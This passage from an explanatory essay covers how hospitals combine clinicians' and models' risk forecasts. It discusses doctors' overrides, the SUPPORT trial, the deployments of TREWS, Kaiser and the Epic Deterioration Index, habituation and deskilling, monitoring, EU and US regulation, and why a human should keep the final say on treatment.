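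The record should have a separate entry for treatment decisions that depart from the forecast. If the woman on the surgical ward has refused intensive care, her doctor has good reason not to book a bed, whatever her risk of dying. Recording that decision as an override of the forecast would make the doctor look like a poor forecaster for respecting her wishes.

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, lists override rates among the things to monitor after a hospital starts using a model. It also argues that having a human in the loop is insufficient when clinicians can't reliably detect errors or lack the time to question outputs. An override rate alone is hard to interpret, because a rate of 2% could mean that the forecasts are excellent or that nobody reads them. The hospital also needs to know whether the overrides improved the forecasts.

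Suppose doctors often raise a combined forecast from 20% to 40%. These overrides improve the Brier score if more than 30% of the patients deteriorate, because 30% is the midpoint. If the true rate is 40%, the hospital would need about 180 such overrides to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. A single doctor may never make that many, so it makes more sense to pool overrides across doctors and compare them by reason. Overrides based on new information might improve the forecasts, while those based on simple disagreement make them worse.

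When a doctor overrides the model to predict that a patient will deteriorate, the staff's response can prevent the deterioration and make the doctor's prediction look wrong. The hospital should therefore record what staff did after each override, and treat a poor score as a reason to review the cases rather than as proof of the doctor's poor judgment.

The way doctors override a model can also affect which model the hospital should use. Alur and colleagues describe a doctor who ignores a risk score for patients with high blood pressure. The score's accuracy then matters only for the doctor's other patients, and the model with the lowest average error overall may not be the best one for them. Alur and colleagues prove that a single model can perform nearly as well as the best model for each of many such doctors, provided that when the doctors ignore the score follows fairly simple rules.

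### From a better forecast to better care

All of this improves the forecast, but a better forecast may not help the patient. The clearest example is the second phase of SUPPORT, the project in which Knaus and colleagues found that combining physicians' forecasts with a formula's was more accurate than using either alone. *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors, Dawson and colleagues, 1995) reported that giving doctors such prognoses did not help patients.

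The trial covered 4,804 patients, and the researchers randomised by medical specialty group. Physicians in the intervention groups received each patient's estimated chance of surviving to each day up to six months, the likely result of resuscitation, and the chance of disability at two months. A specially trained nurse also talked repeatedly with patients, families and staff about what the patients wanted.

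| Outcome | Adjusted ratio, intervention to control (95% CI) |
|---|---|
| Do-not-resuscitate orders (whether and when doctors wrote them) | 1.02 (0.90–1.15) |
| Physicians' knowledge of patients' wishes about resuscitation | 1.22 (0.99–1.49) |
| Days in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before death | 0.97 (0.87–1.07) |
| Reported pain | 1.15 (1.00–1.33) |
| Use of hospital resources | 1.05 (0.99–1.12) |

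Physicians may have learned slightly more about their patients' wishes, but nothing else improved, and reported pain was if anything worse. Patients discussed resuscitation with their doctors in 40% of cases, compared with 37% in the control group. The trial was large and randomised, so it is stronger evidence than most of what hospitals have since learned from deploying models. It shows that giving doctors a good forecast, even with a nurse to help them act on it, can leave care almost exactly as it was, though it doesn't show that accuracy is useless.

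*Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention* considers eleven explanations, including that doctors too readily ignored the nurses, that the intervention was too polite, that it presented the information ineffectively, and that trying to improve one decision at a time was the wrong approach. These explanations call for different remedies, and the trial's results don't establish which are correct.

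Ward alert systems avoid part of the problem by specifying an action to take in response to the forecast. Studies of three deployments reported fewer deaths, but their comparisons were weaker than SUPPORT's.

| Deployment | Who responds to the alert | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS sepsis alert, five hospitals | The patient's own clinicians | Alerts confirmed within three hours or later | 18.7% lower mortality |
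| Kaiser Permanente, northern California | Nurses working remotely, who contact a response team | Hospitals with and without the system | 16% lower risk of death within 30 days |
| Epic Deterioration Index, 11 New Jersey hospitals | A rapid response team | Before and after | 18% lower odds of death in hospital |

TREWS (the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System) monitored 590,736 patients. The analysis covered the 6,877 with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports the 18.7% figure and points out why it may not be causal. An alert may go unconfirmed for hours because the team is small or overwhelmed, and an overwhelmed team's patients may do worse with or without an alert.

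An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose quick confirmation does not change mortality. On quiet shifts, 14% of flagged patients die and staff confirm 80% of alerts within three hours. On busy shifts, 20% die and staff confirm 40% within that time. With equal numbers of patients on each kind of shift, mortality is 16.0% after a quick confirmation and 18.5% after a slow one, a relative difference of about 14%. The researchers adjusted for how severely ill patients were when they arrived, but hospital records contain much less information about how busy the staff were. The bias could also make quick confirmation look less effective than it is, if doctors confirm alerts fastest for the patients who are most obviously dying.

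The TREWS comparison also leaves out patients whose hospitals had no alert, so it is evidence more about responding quickly to an alert than about having the system. The study was an observational cohort, although *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, calls it a trial. The commentary credits much of TREWS's success to its developers' work with nurses and intensive care doctors from the start, which is plausible but untested.

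*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports the Kaiser Permanente study. It compares hospitals with and without the system, which is closer to the question a hospital would ask. The confidence interval for the relative risk, 0.78 to 0.90, excludes a negligible effect, though the hospitals may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. A nurse looked at the patient's record before anyone called the response team, which resembles the review step above.

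The New Jersey hospitals used the Epic Deterioration Index, which recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes from data such as vital signs, laboratory results and nurses' assessments. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* describes an earlier stage of the project, in which a committee set the red alert at a score of 60 out of 100 and decided to send alerts to the rapid response team rather than the attending doctor or bedside nurse.

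RWJBarnabas Health (2026), which owns the hospitals, reports the later results, published in NEJM AI in July 2026. Among 23,132 high-risk patients, the share who died fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced the system. The response team visited patients during 37.5% of high-risk stays, up from 25.3%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

The raw percentages imply 24% lower odds of death, and adjusting for differences between the patients before and after reduces that to 18%. Other changes over the same period could explain more of the fall. If the alerts led nurses to check patients more often, the extra readings would also push some milder cases over the threshold, and the death rate among "high-risk" patients would fall even if nobody's care had improved. RWJBarnabas Health itself attributes the benefit to a combination of staff education, awareness,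 alerts and automatic notification.

Forecast quality is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since eCARTv5 outperformed this index in Edelson and colleagues' comparison. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* describes a different use of the index at Stanford, where a score of 65 alerted the patient's nurse and physician, who were to meet and work through a checklist. In validation, that threshold had a positive predictive value and a sensitivity of about 20% each, so most alerts were false and most deteriorations were missed. Nobody appears to have randomised hospitals between paging a response team and alerting the patient's own clinicians, although that choice may matter more than a difference of a few hundredths in AUC.

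### Why one-off tests mislead

Doctors' behaviour changes as they get used to a model, so a test on their first day with it may not predict how they perform on their hundredth. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist human decisions, most of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. Their paper, *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), distinguishes four effects.

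| Doctor's past access to the model | Access for this patient | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Never | No | 70% |
| Never | Yes | 76% |
| Always | Yes | 72% |
| Always | No | 66% |

The immediate effect is the gain when a doctor first sees the model, here 76 − 70 = +6 points. The habituation effect is the change as the doctor gets used to it, 72 − 76 = −4. Their sum is the global effect, +2, which is the hospital's long-run gain. The skilling effect is the change in doctors' unaided forecasting, measured when experienced users lose access to the model. In this example it is 66 − 70 = −4, so they have become worse at forecasting without help.

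A one-off experiment would show the six-point gain. A long trial might show it too if it randomised patients instead of doctors. Every doctor would then see the model's forecasts for some patients and not for others, and after a while the comparison would be close to 72% with the model against 66% without it. The model would seem to add six points, but four of them would reflect skill that the doctors had lost.

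Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising doctors into groups that always have the model, never have it, gain access to it at different times or lose access at different times. This makes all four effects measurable, but it needs enough doctors to fill the groups and a model that stays the same throughout.

Doctors' use of a model can change quickly. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week evaluation of a tool based on language models in an emergency department. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, yet doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30%, and the odds of their opening it dropped by 28% with each extra hour on shift. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one health system using Epic's sepsis model acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023. Habituation can also be good if doctors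 learn where a model is weak.

The locked first forecasts give a hospital a running record of how accurately its clinicians predict without the model. If accuracy falls year after year, the clinicians may be losing skill, or they may be making less effort because they know a model's forecast will follow. The decline could also come from changes in the patients, and a comparison group of clinicians who don't use the model would help to distinguish that from the other two causes.

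The model needs the same scrutiny, which takes longer when the outcome is rare. The ratio of observed to expected deaths has a standard error of roughly one divided by the square root of the expected number. To detect a 25% error in the overall level of risk at two standard errors, a hospital needs about 64 expected deaths, which would take over a year on a service with five expected deaths a month.

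The choice of outcome can also hide a failing model. The events that the Epic Deterioration Index forecasts include a visit by the response team. If a high score automatically pages the team, the index will look accurate no matter how ill the patient was, so rechecks should use outcomes that the alert doesn't cause.

There is little research on how to oversee combined forecasts well. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, finds that direct evidence on monitoring models in live use is still limited. The questions that *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* lists for future studies include which measures should trigger action and how to audit calibration when outcomes are sparse. Oversight may be even less developed in practice. In *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, Yesil (2026) describes a review of 12 studies of deployed clinical AI, none of which reported a formal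 mechanism for continued oversight by clinicians.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can do so effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under Article 26, organisations using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

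The Act as passed applies the duty to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028. Under either timetable, the duty does not yet apply to a ward model sold as a medical device. Emergency triage systems come under a separate heading, and the proposal would move their date from August 2026 to December 2027.

In the United States, the main question is whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software at all. A 2016 law exempts some decision support for clinicians if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for a recommendation and don't have to rely primarily on it. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA reasoned that clinicians may not have time for this review in an emergency, which counts against exempting software for urgent decisions. In January 2026, the agency revised the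 guidance and relaxed its approach to some software that gives a single recommendation.

Neither set of rules requires a doctor to alter the forecast. The European duty requires that someone be able to intervene, and the American exemption applies only if clinicians can check the forecast. A hospital could use a fixed rule to calculate the risk and still comply with the spirit of these requirements, as long as clinicians can see both inputs, understand the rule and decline to act on the result.

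### What a human final say is for

People defend the doctor's final say on three grounds, and the evidence for them differs a lot.

Human oversight has a mixed record of improving accuracy, as the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues showed. A hospital can find out whether its clinicians' overrides help by scoring them against patient outcomes.

Accountability is a better argument. When a patient dies after a low forecast, her family should be able to ask a person what happened, and that person should have had the power to act differently. Alur and colleagues' method concerns accuracy, but they caution that human decision makers can be critical for accountability even where their framework applies neatly. However, a doctor who clicks "accept" on two hundred forecasts in a shift is only formally accountable for them. The hospital should also name someone to answer for the choice of model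 and rule, because a fault there affects every patient and the doctor on the ward can't fix it.

The strongest argument for giving a human the final say is that a decision depends on the patient's values as well as the forecast. Two women with the same 30% risk of dying after an operation may reasonably choose differently, because one wants any chance of seeing a grandchild born and the other dreads a month on a ventilator. Improving the model's AUC wouldn't change that. However, a human final say doesn't guarantee that anyone will ask patients what they want. In the first phase of SUPPORT, only 47% of physicians knew when their patients wanted to avoid resuscitation. A conversation with the patient protects those values, so the hospital needs to check that it took place.

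Hospitals still have good reason to let doctors override the forecast itself, even if the overrides make it slightly less accurate on average. The loss of accuracy may be small. If doctors override 5% of forecasts and each override adds 0.02 to the squared error, the hospital's Brier score rises by 0.001. In return, the hospital keeps a defence against failures that don't appear in its past data. Suppose a laboratory changes the units it uses to report a blood test, and the model starts to rate kidney failure as normal. This fault would affect every patient on every ward until somebody noticed, whereas one doctor's bad judgement harms only that doctor's patients. Clinicians who are used to rejecting forecasts, and have the authority to do so, are likely to notice sooner, a benefit that a score averaged over ordinary months doesn't measure.

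The case for letting doctors override the combined forecast is weaker if overrides are frequent and clearly harmful. The hospital can then keep the forecast fixed in the record and leave the doctor free to decide on treatment. Some doctors will still act on their own estimate, but their disagreement with the forecast will be visible.

What a forecast may trigger without a human decision should also depend on what happens if it is wrong. A needless visit from a response team takes some staff time, so it seems reasonable to let a forecast of high risk from either the doctor or the model trigger one without prior approval. Wrongly withholding treatment from a patient who is expected to die cannot be corrected afterwards, and it also makes the forecast come true. No forecast, however accurate, should automatically lead to treatment being withheld. A doctor who has examined the patient should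 make that decision, with the patient's agreement wherever possible.
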